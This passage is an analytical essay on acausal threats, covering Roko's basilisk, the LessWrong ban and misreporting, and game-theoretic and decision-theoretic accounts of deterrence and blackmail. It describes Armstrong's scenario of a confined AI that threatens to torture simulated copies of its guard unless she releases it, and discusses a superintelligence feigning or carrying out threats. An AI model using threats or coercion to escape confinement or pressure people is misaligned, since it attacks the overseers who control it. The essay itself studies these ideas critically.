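5. It would accept their suffering for the sake of everyone it saved. Roko called this unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian."

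Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. He wanted to replace CEV with a design that could not punish people who were trying to reduce existential risk. He also suggested a way for donors to escape the threat, based on the Everett interpretation. Someone who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to donate any winnings would win in some branch, and that might count as doing her share.

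LessWrong's page on the argument restates its core with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob, who doesn't exist yet, will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain he will exist, his threat can influence her before he exists.

Bob is less isolated from Alice than a punisher in a distant part of the universe would be, because he comes later and can learn from records what she did. Her refusal would then be an ordinary cause of the punishment, so even a causal decision theorist in her position would have a reason to comply if she were sure that Bob would punish her or something she cared about. Bob, however, would need an unusual decision theory, because if he considered only causal effects, he would see no point in punishing a decision she had already made, and Alice could read this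 in his code.

Nobody has the source code of a future superintelligence, so real people are not in Alice's position. In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. In the threat game's terms, a person who can't tell whether an AI would punish her has no grounds for thinking that *e* is above 0.2. Yudkowsky and others also doubted that the AI would bother to carry out the threat, and thought that a sensible Alice would refuse to pay.

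The critical website RationalWiki lists further assumptions in its article *Roko's basilisk*. This particular AI has to come into existence and have no better use for the resources. If the victims are already dead, it has to reconstruct close copies of them, and the victims must care now about what will happen to those copies. If a person gave five independent conditions even odds, the chance that all of them held would be about 3 per cent, and the punishment would have to be 32 times as bad as complying. Roko himself later mentioned probabilities of around 1 in 500. At those odds, if the AI demanded someone's entire disposable income, the punishment would have to be more than 500 times as bad as giving up that income.

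The targets can also try to stop anyone from building the punisher, an option the threat game leaves out. One commenter told Roko that threats of torture would be more likely to produce a mob with pitchforks than donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks." If enough people reacted this way, the policy would delay the AI's creation, and the AI would have no reason to adopt it. Someone who had not heard the argument would also do better to avoid the subject than to start donating, because Roko expected people who ignored existential risk to escape punishment.

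### The ban and the misreporting

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in an angry reply written partly in capital letters. He wrote that people should accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail, and that only thinking about blackmailers in enough detail could give them a motive. He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the subject from the site, a ban that lasted until October 2015. Roko was not banned, but he left soon afterwards and deleted his posts and comments.

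The argument got its present name, Roko's basilisk, in 2011. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", a basilisk is an image that harms whoever looks at it, and Roko's argument supposedly endangered anyone who read it. LessWrong's ban on discussing the argument made it far better known. Because users could not discuss it there, most people learned about it from RationalWiki and later from journalists, and several errors became established.

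Roko was arguing against building the AI, as Rob Bensinger (2015) points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. A common error is to think he was trying to frighten people into donating. Bensinger also notes that people who describe the basilisk as a fundraising argument never name anyone who used it that way. RationalWiki's article encourages the error by comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward or punishment is so great. However, the article correctly reports that Roko wanted a different design.

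LessWrong users do not seem to have generally believed the basilisk argument. According to LessWrong's page, commenters rejected it from the start, and the only evidence anyone has offered that users took it seriously is the ban on discussing it. Gwern, a writer and regular user, reported that only a few people seemed to take it very seriously. When the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk in 2014, users in the thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* mostly joked about it, and one suggested a page explaining what they actually thought. *Slate* magazine, however, wrote that year that at least some users accepted all of the argument's premises. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a more recent blog post, still calls it a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website.

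IFLScience attributes to Yudkowsky a sentence about someone who had terrible nightmares over the possibility of punishment, but Roko wrote it and Yudkowsky was quoting it in order to reply. Yudkowsky later said that Roko's version had always seemed obviously wrong to him, because an AI with humane values would not torture anyone for this. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky imposed the ban because he wanted to spare other readers the nightmares, feared that some variant of the argument might work, and was outraged that Roko had published something Roko himself thought would put readers in danger.

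Saying only that Yudkowsky did not believe Roko's argument can understate his concern, because he feared that a variant of it might work. In 2010, he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason "to do extremely evil things", and he took the wider class of acausal threats seriously enough to censor discussion of it. He has since called deleting Roko's post a huge mistake.

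### Distress among readers

The idea did distress some people. Roko said that the person with nightmares worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice that the post had psychologically harmed at least some readers. Roko later wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Worried LessWrong readers emailed RationalWiki's editors for help. The ban probably made matters worse for such readers, since the moderators mostly removed arguments against the basilisk.

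A 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users asked whether they had ever felt anxious about Roko's basilisk. Of about 1,600 who answered, 79 per cent said no, 9 per cent said yes, and 12 per cent said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not represent the community. People can also feel anxious about an argument without believing it. Fear of a judge who knows what one has read is older than these thought experiments, and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, compares them with earlier religious ideas.

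Critch has also heard of people whose mental health suffered from thinking about acausal trade. He blames the way people have framed the subject more than the facts, because he thinks discussions have dwelt on the worst imaginable trades instead of asking which trades would be normal or healthy. Critch, who proved some of the theorems about cooperation between programs, does not believe the subject contains any powerful dangerous ideas that survive careful reasoning.

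### When the target may be the simulation

People often combine the basilisk with the idea that the reader may already be in the AI's simulation. Roko did not use it. Stuart Armstrong had described it five months before Roko's post, in a post about an AI that its makers keep confined. The AI threatens to torture simulated copies of its guard unless she releases it, and adds that she may be one of the copies.

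This changes how the threat works. A simulated guard who refuses does so in front of the AI, which can then hurt her. The harm is an ordinary effect of her choice, so a causal decision theorist has to take it into account. Let *s* be the target's probability that she is a simulation, and suppose that complying costs her 4 in either case. If the punisher hurts a simulated refuser with probability *e*, she does better by complying when

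*s* × *e* > 0.2.

Suppose the punisher runs *N* simulations of the target, and she can observe nothing that distinguishes them from the original. If she considers herself equally likely to be the original or any one of the simulations, *s* is *N*/(*N* + 1). With one simulation, *s* is 0.5, which is enough if punishment is certain. If the punisher follows through only a quarter of the time, *s* must exceed 0.8, which takes at least five simulations. As before, no number of simulations is enough if the punisher follows through 20 per cent of the time or less.

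These figures are for a target who is sure the simulations exist. If she isn't, her choice can depend on how she reasons about her own location. For example, she might think there is a 10 per cent chance that a punisher is running 1,000 simulations of her, and that otherwise there are none. If she keeps that 10 per cent fixed and divides it equally among the simulations and the original, *s* is just under 10 per cent and she refuses. But she might instead give a hypothesis more weight the more people there would be in her situation if it were true. The number of simulations then outweighs their low initial probability, *s* rises to about 99 per cent, and she complies. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, so a punisher can't assume that its target uses the one that leads her to comply.

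The simulations must also be detailed enough to have experiences, and predicting a choice may take far less detail. A punisher that needs only 60 per cent accuracy could perhaps manage with a rough description of the target's character, which couldn't suffer or wonder whether it is real. RationalWiki's article adds that an AI in the far future would lack the information to reconstruct someone who had left few traces. Critch argues more generally that distant agents could predict each other much more efficiently by reasoning about each other with arguments or proofs than by running simulations. If he is right, an agent that simulated its targets would do so mainly to harm the simulations.

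Someone who is confident that she is the original has nothing to fear for herself, but she may still care about the simulations. RationalWiki's article argues that the basilisk has no force for people who don't regard a copy as themselves, because they would not feel its pain. That seems hasty, since people also care about suffering that isn't theirs. The article itself quotes a story in which an AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless a man named Tom, whom it will never meet, buys the complete works of the writer Robert Sheckley. Tom can dislike this whatever his theory of personal identity, as long as he cares about puppies and has good reason to believe in Egbert.

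A punisher may face the same uncertainty as its target. It can't rule out that a more powerful agent is simulating it, perhaps to find out whether it tortures people when it has the chance.

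## Whether the punisher would carry out the punishment

A punisher also has a reason to leave its target alone, because hurting her can't change a choice she has already made. Commenters raised this objection to Roko's basilisk in 2010. According to LessWrong, they argued that an AI that already existed would by default see torturing people for past decisions as a waste of resources. The objection applies to every acausal punishment that would leave the punisher worse off.

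### Reasoning back from the last move

In the threat game, the punisher gains 10 if the target complies and loses 2 if it punishes her. Suppose first that the punisher can see what the target does. Whatever she does, the punisher is then better off not punishing her. The target can work this out, so she expects −4 from complying and 0 from refusing, and she refuses.

In another equilibrium, the punisher plans to punish refusal, so the target complies. Neither would gain by changing plans alone, since the target would get −20 by refusing and the punisher loses nothing by planning a punishment it never carries out. But if the target did refuse, the punisher would then prefer not to punish. Game theorists rule out such plans by requiring subgame perfection. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) explains that this means the players' strategies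 must form an equilibrium in every part of the game, including the parts they never reach. The only equilibrium that meets this requirement is the one in which the target refuses and the punisher does not punish.

A distant punisher predicts the target's choice instead of seeing it, but punishing still lowers its payoff by 2 whatever she chose, so a causal decision theorist would never punish. An evidential decision theorist might punish if it were still unsure what the target would do and its readiness to punish were evidence that she would comply. Once it has confidently predicted a refusal, it no longer has that reason, just as someone who can already see the million in the transparent box no longer has an evidential reason to take only that box.

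### Judging the policy in advance

The usual reply is that the punisher should judge its policy, and should do so before it knows what any target will choose. Suppose it predicts perfectly and faces many targets, none of whom would comply without a threat. If a policy of always punishing refusal leads a share *m* of them to comply, the punisher gains 10 from each of these and pays 2 to punish each of the others. The policy pays when

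10*m* > 2(1 − *m*), or *m* > 2/(10 + 2) = 1/6.

If half the targets comply, the punisher gains an average of 4 per target. If a tenth comply, it loses an average of 0.8. With only one target, *m* is the probability that the policy gets her to comply. Targets who would have complied anyway don't count, so to break even, the policy has to get a sixth of those who would otherwise have refused to comply.

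The threshold falls if punishing takes fewer resources. If the punisher lost only 0.01 by punishing a target, its policy would need to change the behaviour of only about one target in a thousand. So the commenters' point about wasted resources has little force against a superintelligence with resources to spare, provided that its policy influences anyone. But harsher punishments presumably take more resources. If the punisher's loss rises in proportion to the harm, a punishment that takes 400 from the target instead of 20 takes 40 from the punisher, and the policy must influence 80 per cent of its targets.

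The punisher could also reduce its losses by punishing only some refusers. A perfect predictor that punishes a quarter of refusers still gives the target a reason to comply. It loses only 0.5 per refuser on average, so it needs to persuade just one target in 21 to comply. But it must then obey a random draw that it would rather ignore, as Hofstadter's players must with their twenty-sided die.

An updateless agent could follow any of these policies, so for anyone who rejects causal decision theory, the objection that the punisher wouldn't follow through is weaker than it looks. In a 2014 comment quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky conceded that most arguments against mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also count against the obvious reason why the basilisk would fail.

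### Intending to retaliate and retaliating

Philosophers had already debated whether it is rational to carry out a threat that it was rational to make, usually with nuclear war as their example. In *Optimal Deterrence*, Brams and Kilgour write that retaliation seems irrational because a country under attack would seem to do better to accept some destruction than to ensure its own ruin in an all-out exchange. But an enemy that expects the country to reason this way has less to fear from attacking.

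Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, mainly discusses the moral version of the problem. He imagines a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only if it sincerely intends to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong and would kill many millions of innocent people. Kavka argues that the nation is right to form this intention, because doing so will very likely prevent the attack. He then argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form it. Such an agent could pledge to retaliate, but a rational intention has to rest on reasons for the act itself, and all of the agent's reasons are for having the intention.

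Kavka later devised a puzzle without the moral complications, which Gauthier (1994) retells in *Assure and Threaten*. A wealthy scholar will pay a million dollars into your account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day. The scholar is very good at judging intentions, but he doesn't care whether you drink. By morning the money is either there or not, and drinking can only make you ill. Kavka concluded that drinking would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to intend to drink and so get the money.

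The puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, except that the scholar responds to what you intend at midnight, while Newcomb's predictor responds to what you will do. A punisher whose target has refused is in much the same position as someone deciding in the morning whether to drink the toxin. It may have benefited greatly from being an agent that punishes, but carrying out the punishment now would only leave it worse off.

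David Gauthier defended retaliation in 1984 on the grounds that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to act on it. On his view, an agent whose threat has failed should carry it out if the threat was worth making given what she knew at the time. In the threat game, a punisher that saw a better than one-in-six chance of changing its target's choice should therefore punish her when she refuses.

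David Lewis disagrees with Gauthier in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He accepts that forming the intention to retaliate can be rational, but he judges the retaliation separately: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He also considers a defense of Gauthier's position. Perhaps you can give yourself an intention to retaliate only by giving yourself a desire that retaliation would satisfy, and retaliating would then be rational. Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would serve that one desire and not your desires as a whole.

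In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. Parfit grants that people who can't deceive each other might do better if they really had a disposition to fulfil threats, but he too denies that it would therefore be rational to act on it.

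The target needs to know whether the punisher would punish her, not whether doing so would be rational. Lewis and Parfit both allow that an agent can have good reason to make itself an irrational punisher. But the dispute over whether punishing is rational affects how many punishers she should expect. If Gauthier's 1984 view is right, any rational agent that found a threat worth making would carry it out, whereas if Lewis and Parfit are right, only agents that had changed themselves or were already vengeful would do so.

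### Gauthier's revision

Gauthier gave up his defence of deterrence in 1994. He still thought it rational to drink the toxin, but he now judged a commitment by whether keeping it leaves the agent better off than if she had made no commitment. He illustrated the difference with two stories about farmers.

In the first story, a farmer who is about to retire to Florida wants help with his harvest. His neighbour will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will help with hers a week later. Once his crops are in, helping her takes work and gains him nothing. But he is still better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone, so Gauthier thinks it rational for him to keep his word. In the second story, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane until one proposes to stop contributing. The other threatens to let the lane go to ruin, though he would rather maintain it alone than lose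 it. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he ends up worse off than if he had said nothing. Gauthier concludes that carrying it out would be irrational, and that a rational agent therefore can't sincerely make the threat.

Acausal trade and acausal punishment differ on this test. In the forest example, the dealer correctly predicts that the buyer will leave a full bag, and she leaves one too. She gets 3, compared with 1 if neither had been willing to cooperate. A punisher that carries out a failed threat gets −2, compared with 0 if it had made no threat.

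However, the test also rules out some useful promises. In Gauthier's example, a farmer gets 5 if he and his neighbour don't exchange help. If they do, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, an average of 6.4. But if he is unlucky, keeping his promise to return her help leaves him with 0, so under the revised test he should break it. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. If he returns it only when he is lucky, she can expect an average of 8, so she doesn't help.

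Player 1 on the donation ladder is like the unlucky farmer because she has to give up $2 and gets nothing in return. An updateless agent would pay in both cases, which makes it closer to the agent Gauthier described in 1984 than to the one he described in 1994. Its willingness to pay after bad luck also allows it to carry out threats that have failed.

Gauthier also found a way to readmit some threats. A firm with a policy of retaliating against every competitor that cuts prices may lose money each time it retaliates. Retaliating can still be rational if the firm is better off with the whole policy than it would have been with none. In the threat game, a punisher with twelve targets, three of whom comply, gains 30 and loses 18 by punishing the rest, so it ends up 12 ahead. If only one complies, it gains 10 and would lose 22 by punishing the other eleven. The threshold is again one in six,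 but it now applies to the share of targets who actually complied, whereas in Gauthier's 1984 account a high enough chance of compliance beforehand was sufficient. The new account never allows what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would wipe out everything the policy had gained if it were carried out.

### Seeming committed

Gauthier's farmers and Parfit's islanders benefit from real commitments because other people can see through false ones. A distant target can't observe the punisher or find out whether it punished anyone else, so her decision depends entirely on her model of it. A causal decision theorist that wanted to threaten her would gain nothing by committing itself to punish, even before it made any prediction, because the commitment couldn't affect her model. Only an agent that takes non-causal dependence into account has a reason to make that commitment.

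Even such an agent would rather she were wrong to expect punishment. Yudkowsky pointed out in the same 2014 comment that a blackmailing AI would much rather have people believe its threat than spend resources carrying it out. Kavka had similarly observed that deterrence in general works through the wrongdoer's beliefs, so bluffing is usually promising. He thought a bluff was likely to fail if the defender was a poor liar or a group that had to decide collectively, or if the wrongdoer was shrewd and knew the defender well. The nation in his example also worries that leaks or spies would expose a bluff.

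A punisher that has no contact with its target cannot lie to her or leak secrets to her, but it can still seem committed to punishing when it isn't. This can happen if it has every feature in her model of it, plus an exception that the model is too coarse to include. For example, she might correctly infer that it was built to follow policies chosen in advance, but not know that its policy is to spare everyone.

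Suppose that a punisher with a real commitment convinces the target with probability *u*, and one with a feigned commitment convinces her with probability *v*. She complies if convinced and refuses otherwise. If the punisher predicts perfectly, real commitment is worth 10*u* − 2(1 − *u*) to it and feigned commitment is worth 10*v*. Real commitment is better when

*u* − *v* > (1 − *u*)/5.

Feigning commitment is worse than real commitment only if it convinces the target less often, by more than 2 percentage points when real commitment works 90 per cent of the time and by more than 10 points when it works half the time. A threat that usually works seldom has to be carried out, so feigning saves the punisher little, and even a slight risk of discovery outweighs the saving. But if the target's model can't distinguish real from feigned commitment, feigning is always at least as good, and it is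 better whenever some targets refuse.

A target who knows that some punishers feign commitment may still comply. If punishers predict her perfectly, she has reason to comply when more than a fifth of those that seem committed really are. But if she can't tell real commitments from feigned ones, each punisher has a reason to feign, and she has no obvious reason to expect that even a fifth are real. The exception would be a group of punishers that reason so similarly that if one feigned commitment, the rest would too. Her general expectation about such punishers might then match what they all do.

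### When the target could know

In a program game, the target's model of the punisher is good enough to predict whether it would carry out the punishment, because she can read its code and the program runs as written. Her model would also be good enough if she could prove from an accurate description that the punisher would punish without exception. Both cases require the detailed knowledge that distant agents are least likely to have.

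She might do better by reasoning about what kind of agent the punisher is. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention a theory that emotions such as revenge evolved because they make retaliation credible. If so, she could expect many evolved beings to be vengeful without knowing anything about a particular one. A being whose enjoyment of punishing refusers outweighed the 2 it lost by doing so would need no other commitment. But its anger would have evolved through dealings with neighbours, and it might feel nothing towards a stranger it only predicts would refuse.

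The target could also consider what she would do in the punisher's place. If she would carry out the threat, that is some evidence that similar agents would too, but little evidence about a superintelligence, the usual punisher in these stories. A superintelligence might understand exactly how coarse a human's model of it is, and so know when it could skip the punishment without her predicting it.

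Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might know each other well enough to rule out hidden defection in a prisoner's dilemma, if both were strongly motivated to cooperate. He asked why anyone would make the same effort to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. In a trade, both partners gain from understanding each other. In the threat game, a target who can't tell whether the punisher is committed refuses, and gets 0 if the punisher is bluffing. A target who knows the punisher is committed complies and gets −4. Knowing this helps her only if the punisher would have punished her for refusing even if she hadn't known.

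### The excluder's temptation

Exclusion doesn't raise this difficulty, because withholding help usually leaves the excluder better off. Suppose two distant agents can each give up 2 units to provide the other with 5. The table compares what an excluder and a punisher would gain by carrying out their sanctions after making their predictions.

| Sanction | Target predicted to cooperate | Target predicted to refuse |
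|---|---|---|
| Punishing instead of sparing | −2 | −2 |
| Withholding instead of helping | +2 | +2 |

An excluder saves just as much by withholding help from cooperators as from defectors. A target therefore has no reason to doubt that it will withhold help if she defects, but she has reason to doubt that it will help if she cooperates. If it withholds help either way, she gains nothing by cooperating. So an excluder needs a commitment to reward cooperators, while a punisher needs a commitment to act against refusers.

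The punisher also gives up the most when its threat fails, while the excluder gives up the most when its policy works. If a threat persuades every target to cooperate and the punisher predicts this correctly, it never has to punish anyone. An excluder whose policy works perfectly has to give up 2 for every cooperator. But its commitment passes Gauthier's revised test, because giving up 2 and receiving 5 leaves it 3 better off than no exchange.

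Whether a threat is credible depends on how carrying it out would affect the agent that makes it, rather than on whether it involves withholding help or doing harm. The farmer who threatens to neglect the lane is only withholding his own work, but he would lose the lane too. Exclusion at a distance can also harm the agents that carry it out, for instance if some of them share the excluded agent's values. Conversely, players 1 and 2 in Treutlein's second example gain by turning to the goal they share, although this harms player 3. They therefore need no commitment to carry out the threat, but they would need one to hold back if player 3 did what they wanted.

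### Ostracism among agents who meet

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen studied when a group can credibly threaten to expel defectors, even if it has no way to commit itself. They begin with a parable about a tribe that hunts together and shares the meat with everyone, including those who stay behind to fish. The elders decide to expel anyone who avoids the hunt. Uurguu stays behind anyway, then points out that the tribe will have more meat per person if it keeps him, because he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow. He asks the tribe to overlook what he did, but it immediately expels him.

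Uurguu's argument is the follow-through objection, and the model shows why it can fail. The players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, and before each round any member can expel another for that round. In the last round everybody defects, since no punishment can follow. The model assumes that group size doesn't matter to members when they all defect, so they lose nothing by expelling someone just before the last round. They are therefore willing to expel anyone who defected in the second-to-last round, so everyone cooperates in that round. The same reasoning extends back to the first round. In earlier rounds the others lose some meat when they expel a hunter, but a member who fails to expel a defector faces expulsion himself. The threat works if players care enough about the next round and an outcast loses more from exile than he would have lost by cooperating.

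This solution works only if members are exactly indifferent about expelling someone before the last round. If expulsion had even a small direct cost, such as a tax to pay for a prison, selfish members wouldn't do it. If it brought a direct benefit, such as the outcast's property, they would expel people whether or not they had defected. Either change destroys cooperation in the model. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that a little morality, meaning a slight pleasure in expelling wrongdoers but no one else, can restore cooperation if the direct costs or benefits are also small.

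Acausal punishment resembles the case with a direct cost, while exclusion at a distance is closer to the case with a direct benefit. An agent that stops helping a distant agent doesn't lose her contribution, as a group would if it expelled a hunter, because what she does for others doesn't depend causally on whether they help her. The excluder also keeps the resources it would have used to help her. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe a similar situation among a few firms that dominate a market. If the firms could expel a competitor for cutting prices, they would generally profit from its absence, so their threat would be easy to believe. The problem would be to stop them from expelling competitors that had done nothing wrong.

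In the tribe, a member who expels somebody without provocation faces expulsion in the next round, but distant agents have no next round and cannot see whom the others have left out. Oesterheld warns that when an agent leaves others out, this is evidence that it is being left out too. That may still restrain distant agents, unless they know their own positions are safe.

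## Whether the target should give in

A punisher gains from threats only if enough targets comply, so the targets' policies affect whether it has any reason to threaten them. Suppose a punisher can tell in advance who would refuse, and doesn't want to waste resources on punishing them. It will threaten only those it expects to comply, so someone who would comply loses 4 and someone who is sure to refuse loses nothing.

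Refusing on principle doesn't work against exclusion. Parfit called a conditional sanction a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both parties, and a warning if it would be worse only for the recipient. An excluder that saves 2 by withholding help is giving a warning, so it has no reason to make an exception for a target who refuses on principle. By refusing, the target loses an exchange that would have left her 3 better off, without deterring anyone.

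### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case for refusal with an example from an earlier paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running, so he runs it only if he predicts that she will pay. When run, the program notifies her by letter.

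A causal decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist pays for the same reason. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he blackmails them both. Either would have paid to commit herself to refusing before he made his prediction.

A functional decision theorist compares what happens under each possible output of her decision procedure. If she would pay on receiving the letter, the blackmailer predicts this and sends it, and she loses $1,000. If she would refuse, he predicts that and sends nothing. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that she is ignoring evidence. She can infer from the letter which decision she is making, but she doesn't assume that she would have received it whatever she decided.

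She doesn't refuse unconditionally, however. Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 per cent of the time. A policy of refusing then has an expected loss of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is still less than the $1,000 she would lose by paying. If his error rate were 0.11 per cent, refusing would lose her $1,100 on average, so she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011 per cent here, apparently by a slip, since that would make the loss only $110.)

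The same calculation applies to the threat game, in which complying takes 4 from the target and punishment takes 20. Let *f* be the chance that a punisher threatens and punishes her even though she refuses. If it would certainly threaten her as a complier, refusing is the better policy when

20*f* < 4, or *f* < 1/5.

As before, a harsher punishment lowers this threshold.

### XOR blackmail

Another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases separates the two older decision theories. A target has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains this. The case is called XOR blackmail, after the logician's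 "exclusive or".

An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would make her certain that she has no termites, while refusing would make her certain that she does. A causal decision theorist refuses, because paying can't get rid of termites. A functional decision theorist also refuses, because her policy determines in which cases she gets the letter but doesn't affect whether she has termites.

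Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent. Targets who pay and targets who refuse both lose $10,000 on average to termites. Those who pay also get the letter 99 per cent of the time, and so lose another $990 on average. They are paying for good news about something the predictor did not influence. He isn't threatening them, because his letter does not make termites any more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she already knows she will. But if she could settle her response before any letter arrived, evidential reasoning would lead her to refuse, because a policy of paying has an expected loss of $10,990 and a policy of refusing has one of $10,000. So she can keep treating her choices as evidence and still avoid the extra loss, if she chooses her policy early enough.

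Considering non-causal evidence is therefore different from being vulnerable to threats. The causal decision theorist ignores such evidence and still pays the mechanical blackmailer, while the functional decision theorist refuses because she considers one kind of non-causal dependence. The table shows how each kind of target responds if the predictors are very accurate and the target is sure she is not a simulation.

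| Situation | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has received the mechanical blackmailer's letter | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| She has received the XOR letter | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| She knows that a distant punisher has committed itself | Refuses | Complies | Refuses if *f* is low enough |

A distant punisher sends no letter, so the closest the target comes to receiving one is when her own reasoning convinces her that the punisher has committed itself. Before then, an evidential decision theorist could take her refusal as evidence that the punisher foresaw it and never made the threat, but afterwards refusal is evidence only of punishment. She may therefore do better to decide on her policy before she thinks about particular punishers in detail, which is close to the advice Yudkowsky gave when he deleted Roko's post.

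### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that refusing is absurd once the threat has arrived. He imagines a woman who will be ruined if an indiscretion becomes public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and the woman is certain that she will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. She has already received the demand, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table," even if people who refuse rarely get such demands.

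Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, partly because they measure success differently. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better. Over a whole life in a world of skilled blackmailers, those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should care about the second comparison, but he doesn't think it shows which choice is rational.

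Such an engineer could also change what the agent wants. In Schwarz's example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald, who would normally do better to pay. If Donald is so proud that he would rather expose them both, refusing is rational even under causal decision theory, and Stormy has no reason to blackmail him. In the threat game, the target's pride would have to lower her payoff from complying by more than 16. A punisher that understood her values could then predict her refusal without considering her decision theory.

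Some defenders of refusal say that the target reading the letter may be only the blackmailer's mental model, in which case refusing prevents the threat from ever reaching the real person. A commenter put this argument to Schwarz, who replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself. Even a causal decision theorist could accept the argument if she cared about the original, but in mechanical blackmail she should refuse only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that she is the model. Refusing saves the original $1,000 if she is the model and costs her an extra $999,000 if she isn't.

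Schwarz also has a more technical objection. To evaluate refusing, a functional decision theorist imagines that her decision procedure responds to the letter by refusing. In most of the scenarios she then imagines, no letter arrives, so she never refuses anyone. Schwarz finds it odd to judge an act by scenarios in which nobody performs it. He adds that there is no good account of what else would be true if a mathematical function gave a different output than it does. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this open problem. It matters for distant threats because a target needs such an account to estimate how often punishers would threaten her if she refused.

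Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. Levinstein and Soares later set out the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

### A bomb in the box

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying so. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

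Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. An agent who would do so almost always finds no bomb there and saves $100. MacAskill objects that this breaks the basic rule that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the better one. The unlucky target of a failed blackmail attempt is in a similar position, since she knows that refusing will ruin her.

The researcher Abram Demski replied that one should judge a policy by its expected value before the agent learns what is in the boxes. By that standard, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. MacAskill answers that someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. An updateless agent can do this too, because "choose whichever I turn out to prefer"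 is the best policy in advance. An updateless agent departs from what her evidence would otherwise recommend only where somebody else has acted on a prediction of how she would respond to that evidence.

MacAskill prefers to apply causal decision theory separately to acts and to character. Paying a blackmailer can then be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who refuses. Lewis and Parfit similarly distinguished forming an intention to retaliate from retaliating, and Parfit applied the distinction to targets as well. In his island story, the enslaved man frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. One day the other man forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The freed man refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the man to become someone who ignores threats but irrational for him to refuse to hand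 over the coconut.

These objections are strongest when giving in can still prevent the harm. Giving in to a distant punisher can't prevent it, so causal decision theory, which Schwarz and MacAskill both favour, also recommends refusing, except in cases like Roko's, where the punisher could check records. An evidential decision theorist who was convinced that a distant punisher had committed itself could also raise a version of their objection against refusing.

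### Punishers that refusal doesn't deter

Refusal protects a target only if the punisher's decision to threaten her depends on whether she would refuse. A punisher that knows roughly how common refusal is, but can't tell individuals apart, has to treat all targets alike. If more than one in six would comply, it gains by threatening everyone, including the refusers. Refusing then helps a target only if it is evidence that others refuse too, often enough to keep compliance below that rate.

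Other punishers may not care how many people refuse, perhaps because they enjoy punishing. In online discussions, people compare such agents to a boulder rolling down a hill. It makes no sense to stand in front of a boulder on principle, and an updateless agent steps aside, as long as doing so doesn't lead anyone to roll more boulders at her. But this gives an agent that wants to make threats a reason to resemble a boulder. The target has to work out why a punisher ignores refusals, and in particular whether it came to do so because it expected people like her to give in.

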